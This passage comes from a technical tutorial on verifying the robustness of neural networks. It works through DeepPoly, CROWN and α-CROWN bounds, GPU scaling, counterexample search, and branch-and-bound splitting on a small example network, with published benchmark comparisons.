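x7 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1)
 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1 − x2) + 2
 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The box analysis gave 4, but here x2 cancels, as e₂ did in the zonotope. The lower bound is 0 + 0 = 0, whereas the zonotope's was −1. The ReLU on x7 is therefore stable, and DeepPoly sets x9 = x7 without any approximation.

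For x8 = x5 − x6, the upper bound uses the lower bound of x6, because x6 has a negative coefficient:

x8 ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) − 0 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 2.

Similarly, x8 ≥ −2, so x10 lies between 0 and 0.5·x8 + 1. Bounding the output x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 then takes several substitutions. For each line, the last column shows the bound we would get by stopping there and inserting the stored intervals.

| Variables left | Upper bound on x11 | Number |
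|---|---|---|
| x9, x10 | x9 + x10 + 1 | 6 |
| x7, x8 | x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 | 6 |
| x5, x6 | 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 | 6 |
| x3, x4 | 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 | 6 |
| x1, x2 | x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4 | 5.5 |

Only the last substitution tightens the bound. Before it, the stored intervals allow x3 and x4 to both equal 2, which no input achieves. The lower bound on x11 is 1, so DeepPoly places x11 in [1, 5.5], compared with [1, 7] for the box and [−0.25, 5.5] for the zonotope.

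For property A, DeepPoly adds a new variable for the difference x11 − x12 and back-substitutes from there:

x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1 ≥ 1.

This proves A, and the lower bound is exact, whereas the zonotope's lower bound was only 0.25. Property B stays unproven because the upper bound of 5.5 exceeds 5.2. The bound is 0.5 above x11's true maximum of 5, and all of that excess comes from x6. At the input (1, 1), where x11 reaches its maximum, x6 is 0 but its upper line equals 1, and x6 enters the bound with coefficient 0.5.

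### The cost of substituting from every layer

DeepPoly runs a separate back-substitution for each neuron in each hidden layer, rather than a single one from the output. It needs numeric bounds l and u on the input of every unstable ReLU before it can draw that ReLU's lines.

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, describe back-substitution as matrix multiplication. The coefficients of all N neurons in a layer form the rows of a matrix. Substituting through one earlier affine layer multiplies this matrix by that layer's weights, which takes about N³ operations. Each layer needs one multiplication for every affine layer before it, so for L layers the total grows as L²N³. Zonotopes have the same growth in the worst case, but the original DeepPoly always does this much work, even if few neurons are unstable.

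Singh and colleagues mention that one can save time by stopping the substitution at an intermediate layer or by carrying it through to the input for only some of the neurons. Either shortcut can loosen the bounds. In the table above, stopping one step early gives a bound of 6 instead of 5.5.

A more drastic shortcut takes all the hidden-layer intervals from a box analysis and back-substitutes only from the output. Müller and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP, a verifier that does this, with GPUPoly, ERAN's graphics-processor version of the full DeepPoly analysis. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 3,010 neurons, at ε = 8/255, CROWN-IBP proved robustness for none of the 9,844 correctly classified images and GPUPoly for 7,291. On a network trained with CROWN-IBP's bounds, at ε = 0.3, CROWN-IBP proved 9,332 of 9,820 images robust and GPUPoly 9,338. The shortcut therefore works well on networks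 whose training has made the intervals tight. It was also much faster, taking 130 microseconds per image on the first network, compared with about 9 milliseconds for GPUPoly.

GPUPoly speeds up the full analysis by processing the neurons of a layer in parallel, since none of them depends on the others. It also uses the structure of convolutional layers, where each neuron reads only a small window of the layer before. If a neuron reads a 3 × 3 window and each neuron in that window reads a 2 × 2 window, then the expression two layers back involves only a 4 × 4 window. GPUPoly calculates the size and position of these windows in advance and multiplies small, dense matrices instead of huge ones filled mostly with zeros. According to Müller and colleagues, standard GPU libraries ran out of memory on networks of about 170,000 neurons because they don't use this structure.

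GPUPoly also saves time by skipping back-substitution for neurons that a quick box analysis has already shown to be stable. The ReLU relaxation is exact for a stable neuron, so tighter bounds on its input would not change it. In the example, the box analysis puts x7 in [0, 4], which is enough to set x9 = x7. The final bound on x11 is still 5.5 because the substitution passes through x7 without using its upper limit of 4.

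Müller and colleagues compared the two programs on 500 images per network. They verified the same number of images, with these median times:

| Network | DeepPoly on a 14-core processor | GPUPoly on one V100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 3,010 neurons | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,000 neurons | 271 s | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 230,000 neurons | 309 s | 4.54 ms |

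The speedup in the last row is about 68,000-fold, far more than the change of hardware is likely to explain. That network was trained with DiffAI, so a box analysis probably settles most of its neurons. GPUPoly also analysed a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds. However, Serre, Müller and colleagues report in the poster version of *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* that GPUPoly takes as long as DeepPoly on networks trained against adversarial attacks. Such training doesn't aim for tight intervals, which may leave GPUPoly little work to skip.

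### CROWN and the choice of lower slopes

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) independently developed nearly the same analysis in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Their method, CROWN, builds on Fast-Lin, which bounds an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), as DeepZ does. CROWN keeps the upper line and gives the lower line a slope of 1 if u ≥ −l and 0 otherwise. It then substitutes backwards to the input, and its computation also grows as L²N³.

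Zhang and colleagues searched for the largest ε that each method could certify, whereas ERAN checks one fixed ε. On an MNIST network with layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified an average ε of 0.00997, 21 percent larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00823, but took 3.6 seconds instead of 1.5. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, the improvement was 26 percent. The two methods differ mainly in the slope of the lower line, so these figures measure fairly directly how much it helps to choose that slope freely.

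Later authors usually treat DeepPoly and CROWN as the same analysis. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, call them equivalent, and Müller and colleagues say they are equally precise. The two differ slightly in how they bound activation functions. For sigmoid and tanh, CROWN finds a tangent to the curve by binary search, while DeepPoly uses the slopes at the two ends of the interval. When the two candidate lower bounds for ReLU tie, at u = −l, CROWN chooses y ≥ x and DeepPoly chooses y ≥ 0.

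Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but our example has nothing else. With CROWN's choice, the lower bound for property A becomes

x5 + x6 + 1 ≥ x3 + x4 + 1 = 2·x1 + 1 ≥ −1,

and the proof fails. Neither rule is better in general. Like DeepZ's rule, both ignore the property that the analysis is supposed to prove.

α-CROWN removes this limitation. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, start from the observation that the lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1. If x is positive then αx ≤ x, and if x is negative then αx ≤ 0, so y ≥ αx always holds. Each unstable neuron gets its own slope, and back-substitution produces a lower bound L(x, α) and an upper bound U(x, α) on the output that are linear in the input x. The best bounds are then

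max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)) and min over α of (max over x of U(x, α)).

Interval arithmetic solves the inner problem exactly because L and U are linear in x. The outer problem requires a search, and α-CROWN uses gradient ascent for a lower bound and gradient descent for an upper one. It starts from CROWN's slopes and computes how the bound responds to a small change in each slope. It then moves all the slopes in the direction that improves the bound, resets any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest end, and repeats the back-substitution with the new slopes. The search may miss the best slopes, but every set of slopes it tries gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

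For property A, call the slopes for the first two ReLUs α₅ and α₆, and let a box analysis supply the fact that x7 is never negative. Then

x11 − x12 ≥ α₅·x3 + α₆·x4 + 1 = (α₅ + α₆)x1 + (α₅ − α₆)x2 + 1,

whose minimum over the input square is 1 − 2·max(α₅, α₆). CROWN's slopes of 1 give −1. As the search lowers them the bound rises, and A is proved once both are below 0.5. At 0 the bound reaches the exact value of 1.

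Lower slopes can affect upper bounds too. For example, the upper bound on x8 = x5 − x6 contains −α₆·x4. The slope that is best for one bound may be bad for another, so LeCates and Wu optimise the lower and upper output bounds separately, each with its own slopes. They also keep separate slopes for the back-substitutions that start from different hidden layers.

Tuning the slopes also recovers much of the precision DeepPoly loses by keeping only one lower bound. As Xu and colleagues explain, if the intervals at all the ReLUs are fixed, the best slopes give the same output bound as a linear program that includes both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than that linear program, because changing the slopes in early layers also tightens the intervals in later ones, which the linear program has to treat as constants. They say α-CROWN is also one or two orders of magnitude faster than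 the linear program.

However, no choice of slopes proves property B. Every coefficient in the substitutions for the upper bound on x11 is positive, so the substitutions use only the upper lines. The intervals that determine those lines are already exact for x3, x4 and x8, and x7 is known to be stable. The bound therefore stays at 5.5 as long as the analysis encloses each ReLU separately over the whole input square.

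According to LeCates and Wu, the two best tools in both the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, build on α-CROWN. Both tools add branch and bound. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

### Max pooling and attention

If the lower bound of one variable in a max-pooling group exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, DeepPoly sets the output equal to that variable, which is exact. Otherwise, it uses the variable with the highest lower bound as the output's linear lower bound and the largest upper bound in the group as its constant upper bound. For a group with ranges [0, 3] and [1, 2], the output is at least the second variable and at most 3. The constant upper bound is sound, but it doesn't depend on earlier variables, so back-substitution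 stops there and any cancellation further back is lost.

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, need more. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas an attention layer multiplies values that both depend on the input. The analysis therefore needs linear bounds on a product. If x lies in [l, u] and y in [m, v], then (x − l)(y − m) and (x − l)(v − y) cannot be negative, and multiplying them out gives

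m·x + l·y − l·m ≤ x·y ≤ v·x + l·y − l·v.

Attention also uses softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them, so the exponential and the division need linear bounds too. Once every operation has linear bounds, back-substitution works as before, though each bound adds imprecision.

ETH Zurich lists ERAN as supporting fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, but does not list attention. Ladner and colleagues report that the library behind α,β-CROWN handles transformers. LeCates and Wu name softmax and products as future work for their own program.

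### DeepZ and DeepPoly compared

ETH Zurich's ERAN page compares the two domains on large convolutional networks, all trained with DiffAI. The figures first appeared in the 2019 paper by Singh and colleagues. The percentages are out of the correctly classified images among the first 100 in each test set.

| Network | ε | DeepZ proved | DeepPoly proved | DeepZ time | DeepPoly time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
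| MNIST ConvBig | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s | 50 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s | 61 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s | 88 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s | 400 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.006 | 50% | 52% | 39 s | 322 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s | 331 s |

DeepPoly's advantage appears at the larger values of ε, where more neurons are unstable and the shape of the ReLU approximation matters more. Singh and colleagues write that DeepPoly was always more precise on their benchmarks, but DeepZ is ahead by about one image in the second row. That difference is weak evidence about which domain is better at that ε, but it does show that DeepZ can succeed where DeepPoly fails. This is expected, since neither ReLU approximation contains the other. On a smaller MNIST network trained with DiffAI, DeepZ was also slightly ahead up to ε = 0.1, but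 fell behind by 53 to 70 percent at 0.12.

DeepPoly was 3 to 10 times slower than DeepZ on these networks. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the many zero weights in convolutional layers, which DeepZ's representation exploited better. On fully connected networks, DeepPoly was faster and more precise. For a nine-layer MNIST network with 1,810 hidden units and ordinary training, it proved 69 percent of the properties at ε = 0.01, compared with 46 percent for DeepZ, and ran up to 4 times faster.

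The largest differences occurred with smooth activation functions. On a tanh network trained against adversarial attacks, DeepZ proved 1 percent of the properties at ε = 0.015 and DeepPoly 94 percent. On a sigmoid network at ε = 0.03, DeepZ proved 23 percent and DeepPoly 80 percent. Singh and colleagues also applied DeepPoly to rotated images by dividing the range of angles into small steps.

The network matters at least as much as the domain. Müller and colleagues later ran the same DeepPoly analysis at ε = 0.3 on an MNIST network, also called ConvBig and trained with DiffAI, and verified 441 of 487 images (91 percent). The 43 percent in the table evidently came from a different network.

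These running times are now out of date. LeCates and Wu's Luna, a C++ program for the box, DeepPoly and α-CROWN analyses, gives an idea of current speeds. They ran α-CROWN on benchmarks from the 2025 competition, with 20 rounds of slope tuning, using one A100 GPU. On classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Luna averaged 13.3 seconds per instance. The standard Python implementation, auto_LiRPA, averaged 25.4 seconds and produced equally tight bounds. On another set of image classifiers, with up to 7.4 million weights, Luna averaged 3.1 seconds.

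On 40 processor cores without a GPU, Luna finished 170 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances within the five-minute limit, and auto_LiRPA finished 100. An instance counted as finished once its bounds were computed, whether or not they were tight enough to prove the property. The running times were longer than GPUPoly's few milliseconds, partly because α-CROWN repeats the back-substitution in every round of tuning and partly because Luna takes about half a second to start.

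## When the output region crosses the decision boundary

DeepPoly's upper bound of 5.5 on x11 proves neither property B (x11 ≤ 5.2), which is true, nor property C (x11 ≤ 4.5), which is false. To tell such cases apart, a verifier has to run the real network on concrete inputs.

### The margin check

For a classifier with r classes, the analysis ends with r − 1 subtractions, one for each margin of the correct class k over another class j. It computes a lower bound Lⱼ on each margin:

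Lⱼ ≤ fₖ(x') − fⱼ(x') for every x' in the perturbation set.

If every Lⱼ is positive, class k has the highest score on the whole set and the network is locally robust there. DeepPoly computes these bounds as it did for property A, by adding a variable for each margin and back-substituting. TUMcps' *Example*, a tutorial for CORA, instead subtracts the correct class's score from all the scores. The correct class then has a score of 0, and the check passes if every other class has an upper bound below 0.

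If some Lⱼ is zero or negative, the output shape touches or crosses the decision boundary, where class k ties with class j. DeepPoly's shape then contains a point whose margin is exactly Lⱼ, and the back-substitution shows how to find it. Start from the input endpoints that gave the final number, go forward through the network, and set each variable to whichever of its linear bounds the substitution used. Here is the point behind the upper bound on x11, next to what the network really computes from the same input:

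| Variables | Point in DeepPoly's shape | Real values at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| x3, x4 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| x5, x6 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| x7, x8 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| x9, x10 | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| x11 | 5.5 | 5 |

The columns first differ at x6, and all the excess in the bound comes from there. No input to the network produces the values in the middle column.

### Properties B and C

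The input (1, 1) is still worth trying, because running the network once takes very little compute. It gives x11 = 5, which exceeds 4.5 but not 5.2, so (1, 1) is a counterexample to C but not to B. Since the exact range of x11 is [1, 5], B has no counterexample, and DeepPoly's failure to prove it is a false alarm. In general, DeepPoly proves x11 ≤ t when t ≥ 5.5 and raises a false alarm when 5 ≤ t < 5.5. When t < 5, the property is false.

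Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022) describe the same test in *PRIMA* for their extension of ERAN, which relaxes several neurons jointly and passes the resulting constraints to an optimisation solver. If the solver's best solution violates the property, they run the real network on it to check whether the violation is genuine.

We don't know the exact output range of a real network, so even if a candidate counterexample turns out to satisfy the property, another input may still violate it. Suppose we ask whether x11 is always at least 1.5. It isn't, since (0, 0) gives 1. DeepPoly's lower bound is also 1, but its final expression is the constant 1, so it doesn't show which input to try. If we tried (1, 1), we would get 5 and still not know whether the property holds.

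The size of the shortfall also doesn't reliably indicate whether a property is false. For property C, which is false, the bound on 4.5 − x11 is −1. With CROWN's choice of slopes, the bound on the margin in property A is also −1, but A is true with a margin of at least 1 everywhere.

### Searching for a counterexample

When ERAN fails to prove robustness, it searches the perturbation set for an adversarial example, in both its complete and incomplete modes. If it finds one, it prints the image with the wrong label and the correct one. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab doesn't name the search method in its documentation, but a common one is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a point in the perturbation set, computes how the margin responds to each input value, and changes all the values slightly to lower the margin. If this moves the point outside the set, PGD returns it to the nearest point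 inside. It repeats this process until the margin is no longer positive or it reaches a step limit.

The example network shows how such a search can miss. For property C, PGD tries to raise x11. If it starts at the original image (0, 0), the slopes are all zero under the usual convention for ReLU, and the search never moves. With small steps from a random starting point, there are three outcomes:

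- From 3/8 of the square, the search reaches (1, 1) and refutes C.
- From another 3/8, it ends on the right-hand edge with x11 = 3, where no small step raises x11 any further.
- From the remaining quarter, x5 and x6 are both 0, so x11 is flat and the search stays where it is.

The probability that ten random starts all miss the counterexample is about 0.9 percent, compared with 46 percent for 100 random inputs. Finding no counterexample this way still doesn't prove that the network is robust. Roth (2021) points out more generally that testing a model against specific attacks tells us little about its robustness to stronger attacks that weren't tested.

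Charon, a verifier by Anderson and colleagues, starts by searching for a counterexample. It minimises the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and stops if the result is zero or negative. Otherwise it attempts a proof, using the point the search found to choose which abstract domain to try and, if the proof fails, where to divide the input region.

### What follows from each verdict

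If the verifier is sound and has no bugs, a "verified safe" result applies to every input in the ball, and therefore to every smaller ball around the same image.

A "verified unsafe" result comes with an adversarial image that anyone can run through the network, although a counterexample with a margin very close to zero may disappear on different hardware. The image refutes robustness at this ε and at every larger one, but it doesn't show how common such images are in the ball. Property C, for example, fails on only 1/128 of its input set.

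"Failed" may mean only that the abstraction was too coarse, as Singh and colleagues point out in the DeepZ paper, so it is not evidence that the network is vulnerable at this image. The unsuccessful search for a counterexample doesn't show that the image is safe either.

Other tools make the same distinction. *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a MathWorks guide to verifying aircraft collision-avoidance networks in MATLAB, calls the third verdict "unproven". This can be the most common verdict. In another MathWorks example, which used 500 images of digits and a perturbation of 0.1, the software returned "verified" for 38 images, "unproven" for 462 and "violated" for none. Based on these counts alone, between 38 and 500 of the images could be robust.

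### Bracketing the true robust accuracy

Call a network's robust accuracy the share of test images that it classifies correctly and on which it really is locally robust. Nobody can usually compute this number for a large network, but proofs and attacks enclose it. Every image that a sound verifier certifies is robust, and no attack can succeed on a robust image. So

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of images classified correctly on which no attack has succeeded.

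The SRI Lab publishes both ends of this range for networks that it analysed with PRIMA. Müller and colleagues define the table's upper bound as the number of properties that they could not falsify. Subtracting the certified images from this number leaves the undecided ones. These are five of the rows, each for the first 1,000 test images:

| Network | Training | ε | Correct | Upper bound | Certified | Undecided |
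|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6x100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 960 | 842 | 510 | 332 |
| MNIST 9x100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 947 | 820 | 428 | 392 |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 929 | 804 | 775 | 29 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | against attacks | 2/255 | 631 | 613 | 483 | 130 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | for certification | 8/255 | 289 | 253 | 249 | 4 |

For the 6x100 network, 118 of the 960 correctly classified images have a known counterexample, 510 are proven robust, and the other 332 are unresolved. Its robust accuracy over all 1,000 images is therefore between 51.0 and 84.2 percent. The range for the residual network (ResNet) is much narrower, from 24.9 to 25.3 percent, largely because its training made it easy to certify. The narrow range doesn't make it a good network, since it misclassifies 711 of the 1,000 images even without perturbation.

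Robustness percentages depend on which images are counted in the total. ERAN prints the number of images it proved robust as a ratio of those the network classified correctly. For the ResNet, that ratio is 86 percent, while its certified accuracy, which is calculated over all the test images, is 24.9 percent.

The number of undecided images depends on the verifier as well as the network. Müller and colleagues report that DeepPoly alone verifies only about 16 percent of the images on the 6x100 network, so it fails on roughly 800 of the 960 correctly classified ones. PRIMA, which has average runtimes of up to 160 seconds per image, proves about 350 of these 800 images robust, so DeepPoly's failures on them were false alarms. Another 118 have counterexamples, and the remaining 332 may or may not be robust.

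The upper bound depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for counterexamples. For the CIFAR-10 ConvBig network, an earlier version of the paper, *PRIMA* by Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), gives an upper bound of 613. The published version gives 550, with the same 631 images classified correctly and almost the same number certified. So for 63 images, the 2021 search missed counterexamples that were found a year later.

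The published paper also leaves no undecided images for the ResNet, since the upper bound and the certified count are both 248. This conflicts slightly with the 249 certified images on ERAN's page, because a certified count can't exceed a valid upper bound for the same network and images. Neither source explains the difference. The number of correctly classified images also differs between them (289 versus 290), so the two runs probably differed.

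Proofs and attacks can also put upper and lower bounds on the worst-case error of a network that outputs a number instead of a class. In the 2021 version, Müller and colleagues analyse a network with more than 100,000 neurons that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. Its average error on unaltered images is 7.37 degrees. When each pixel can change by up to 1/255, GPUPoly proves that the average worst-case error is at most 10.35 degrees, and PRIMA lowers this bound to 10.17. Attacks give a lower bound on the average worst-case error because each one finds an error that the network actually makes.

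### Why failures increase with ε, depth and unstable neurons

At the input (0.5, 0.2), all four ReLUs in the example network have positive inputs. They stay stable for ε up to 0.15, so the network is the affine function x11 = 1 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 on this region. DeepPoly's bounds are then exact, and a false alarm about x11 is impossible. At ε = 0.3, two of the ReLUs are unstable, and DeepPoly's upper bound on x11 is about 3.64, while the true maximum is 3.6.

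A wider interval also makes each approximation worse. If a ReLU's input lies in [−w, w], the approximation's upper line exceeds the true output by up to w/2, so doubling the interval's width doubles the largest error. But some of the additional failures are genuine, because a larger ball can contain new counterexamples.

The errors compound from layer to layer. The next affine layer multiplies them by its weights and adds the results, some of which may cancel. Its intervals become wider, which makes more ReLUs unstable and increases the error from each unstable one. Müller and colleagues warn that the total error can grow exponentially with the number of layers. If it doubled at every layer, for example, it would be 256 times larger after eight layers. They attribute the growth mainly to approximating each neuron separately, which ignores how neurons in the same layer depend on each other.

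ERAN's table is consistent with this. The 6x100 and 9x100 networks have the same layer width, kind of training and ε, but despite their names they have five and eight hidden layers. The undecided share of correctly classified images is 35 percent for the shallower network and 41 percent for the deeper one. For two similar networks with 200 neurons per layer and ε = 0.015, the share is 22 percent with five hidden layers and 30 percent with eight. The deeper of these two is harder to verify, but it has fewer known counterexamples, 39 compared with 71, so the available attacks don't suggest that it is less robust. However, two pairs of networks are a small sample, and nobody knows how many of the undecided images are robust.

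The number of unstable neurons also helps explain why one domain does better than another on the same network. Singh and colleagues found that DeepPoly proved more properties than DeepZ on two ordinarily trained MNIST networks and left fewer hidden neurons unstable.

### What to do with an undecided input

More computation may settle the question. A user can give the search more starting points, or switch to a verifier that splits the problem into cases or relaxes neurons jointly. For each image, PRIMA runs DeepPoly or GPUPoly first and uses slower, more precise methods only if they fail. For small networks, computing an exact answer may be practical. ERAN's complete mode took between 1.1 and 111 seconds on average on ten properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

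Another option is to try to prove the property over a smaller input region. For property C, suppose both inputs range over [−r, r] instead of [−1, 1]. DeepPoly's upper bound on x11 becomes 1 + 4.5r, and the true maximum is 1 + 4r. DeepPoly therefore proves C for every r up to about 0.78, while counterexamples exist for every r above 0.875. For a real image, repeating the proof and the attack at several values of ε gives a similar range. Knowing that an image is safe up to ε = 0.02 and unsafe at ε = 0.05 is usually more useful than a single "Failed" at ε = 0.03.

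Undecided images belong in their own category. Someone who needs a guarantee has to treat them as uncertified, but counting them as vulnerable would be a mistake when comparing networks, because the network with the higher certified accuracy may only be easier to verify. Of the two MNIST networks with 200 neurons per layer, the shallower one is certified on 690 images and the deeper one on 624, but the upper bounds on the number of robust images are 901 and 911. The ranges overlap almost entirely, so these results don't show which network is more robust.

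## Closing the gap by splitting cases and relaxing neurons jointly

DeepZ, DeepPoly and α-CROWN all stop at an upper bound of 5.5 for x11, so they can't prove property B (x11 ≤ 5.2), even though the true maximum is 5. A short argument proves it by treating inputs where x8 is positive separately from those where it is negative.

If x8 ≥ 0, the ReLU passes x8 through unchanged, so x10 = x8 and

x11 = x7 + x8 + 1 = 2·x5 + 1 ≤ x3 + 3 = x1 + x2 + 3 ≤ 5.

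If x8 ≤ 0, then x10 = 0 and

x11 = x7 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1 ≤ x1 + 3 ≤ 4.

Every input belongs to at least one of the cases, so x11 never exceeds 5. This bound is the exact maximum, and it proves B. The split helps because all of the excess in DeepPoly's bound came from x6, which cancels in the first case. The bound of 4 in the second case is still loose (the true maximum there is 3), but proving B doesn't require a tighter one.

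### Branch and bound

Branch and bound turns this trick into an algorithm. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) builds it from two parts, an incomplete verifier and a rule for choosing the next ReLU. Starting with the whole perturbation set as the only open subproblem, a typical version works like this:

1. Take an open subproblem and bound the property on it with a fast analysis such as DeepPoly. If the bound proves the property there, close the subproblem.
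2. If it doesn't, run the real network on a promising input. If that input violates the property, stop and report a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose an unstable ReLU and replace the subproblem with two new ones, in which the ReLU's input is at least 0 and at most 0 respectively.
4. When no open subproblems remain, the property is true.

For property C (x11 ≤ 4.5), the search ends at step 2 with the counterexample (1, 1).

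Every split leaves fewer unstable ReLUs, so the splitting must end. Once all the signs in a subproblem are known, the network is an affine function there. A linear program, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints, can then find the function's exact minimum or show that no input produces those signs. Adding splitting to an incomplete verifier therefore makes it complete.

A verifier can also split the input region. If we halve the range of x1 in the example, DeepPoly's bound on the half with x1 ≥ 0 is about 5.33, so B needs further splits. Input splitting works well for networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five. An image has thousands of pixels, and halving the range of one of them usually changes very little. The simplest rule halves the widest input range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that this rule ignores how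 the network depends on each input.

### Using the constraints that a split adds

Knowing that x3 ≥ 0 does more than make one ReLU exact, because it also rules out half of the input square. Plain back-substitution ignores this, and the bounds can suffer. Take property A, whose margin is x5 + x6 + 1. In the case x3 ≥ 0 we have x5 = x3, and using x6 ≥ 0 gives

x11 − x12 ≥ x3 + 1 = x1 + x2 + 1.

Over the whole square, the right-hand side has a minimum of −1 at (−1, −1), where x3 is negative. This is worse than the bound of 1 that DeepPoly found without splitting.

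We can repair this by subtracting a multiple of the constraint. Since x3 ≥ 0 in this case, subtracting β·x3 for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the result is still a valid lower bound:

x11 − x12 ≥ (1 − β)(x1 + x2) + 1.

For β between 0 and 1, the minimum over the square is 2β − 1, and β = 1 gives the exact value of 1. The β in α,β-CROWN stands for these multipliers, one for each split. The program tunes them by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes α. This step needs no linear programming solver, so a graphics processor can bound many subproblems at once.

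Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*, reuse linear bounds that earlier verifiers computed and threw away. DeepPoly's final expression in the example was x11 ≤ x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4. Any counterexample to B must therefore satisfy

x1 + 0.5·x2 > 1.2.

Since x2 is at most 1, x1 must be above 0.7, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be above 0.4. These bounds shrink the square to a rectangle with 4.5 percent of its area. On this rectangle x3 is always positive, and back-substitution shows that x8 is at least 0.7. Both ReLUs are stable, so x11 = 2·x3 + 1 ≤ 5. This proves B without splitting cases. CORA discards inputs in a similar way, using the noise symbols of a zonotope.

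This shrinking step, which they call relaxed clipping, needs only a simple formula for each input. A slower version, complete clipping, tightens the bounds of selected neurons by solving a small optimisation problem with one unknown multiplier. Zhou and colleagues found it about 880 times as fast as the commercial solver Gurobi, with comparable accuracy. On a benchmark of controllers for a small flying robot, clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 percent. On a cart-pole balancing task, the running time fell from 1,602 seconds to 142. The largest quadrotor problem timed out without clipping, but complete clipping solved it in 104,614 seconds (about 29 hours).

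### Which neuron to split

The example has three unstable ReLUs, and some are better to split than others. The table shows DeepPoly's upper bound on x11 in each case, using the interval [−2, 2] for x8 wherever it remains unstable.

| Split on | Bound if the input is ≥ 0 | Bound if the input is ≤ 0 | Proves B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 | 5.5 | 3 | no |
| x4 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| x8 | 5 | 4 | yes |

A verifier that splits on x3 first closes one case but makes no progress on the other, so it has to split again. A bad choice near the top of the search tree is particularly wasteful because the verifier repeats much of the same work in both branches.

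Trying every split, as in the table, takes too long on a large network. A common rule called BaBSR scores each unstable ReLU by a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB), the default in α,β-CROWN, uses these scores to make a shortlist, then tries each shortlisted split and compares the resulting bounds.

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, simulate two levels of splits instead of one. This takes longer per decision, so they do it only near the top of the tree, where a good decision saves the most work, and then return to a cheaper rule. In the solver Marabou, they count how many other neurons become stable in each branch and combine the counts a and b as

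a·b/(a + b + 1).

The formula favours balanced splits because the verifier has to finish both branches. A split that stabilises nine neurons in one branch and one in the other scores about 0.8, while a split that stabilises five in each scores about 2.3. α,β-CROWN instead scores splits by how much they improve the bounds.

Trial splits can also produce facts that hold without the split. If a neuron's input is positive in both branches, it is positive throughout the current subproblem, so the verifier can treat that ReLU as stable from then on. Davis and colleagues use such facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN. CROWN chooses the slope of a ReLU's lower line from l and u, so a tighter interval can change the slope and loosen a later bound. With lookahead, the two verifiers solved up to 57 percent more instances than with their usual rules.

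NeuralSAT also uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of signs is impossible or safe, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

### The exponential worst case

With n unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about a million for 20 neurons. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ has 91 digits. In practice, a verifier closes most branches long before fixing every sign. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved all 186 collision-avoidance instances in the 2026 competition, which had a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

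No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark by Edoardo Manino that translates 3-SAT formulas into ReLU networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. Deciding whether such values exist is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance in polynomial time.

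It isn't hard to see how a network can encode a formula. Represent true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

equals 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 if it is true. Adding up one such neuron per clause gives 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. The network's inputs can also be fractions, so a second output has to detect those. For an input x between 0 and 1, the expression

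ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive everywhere in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums 0. A verifier that could always find such an input quickly, or prove that there is none, would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

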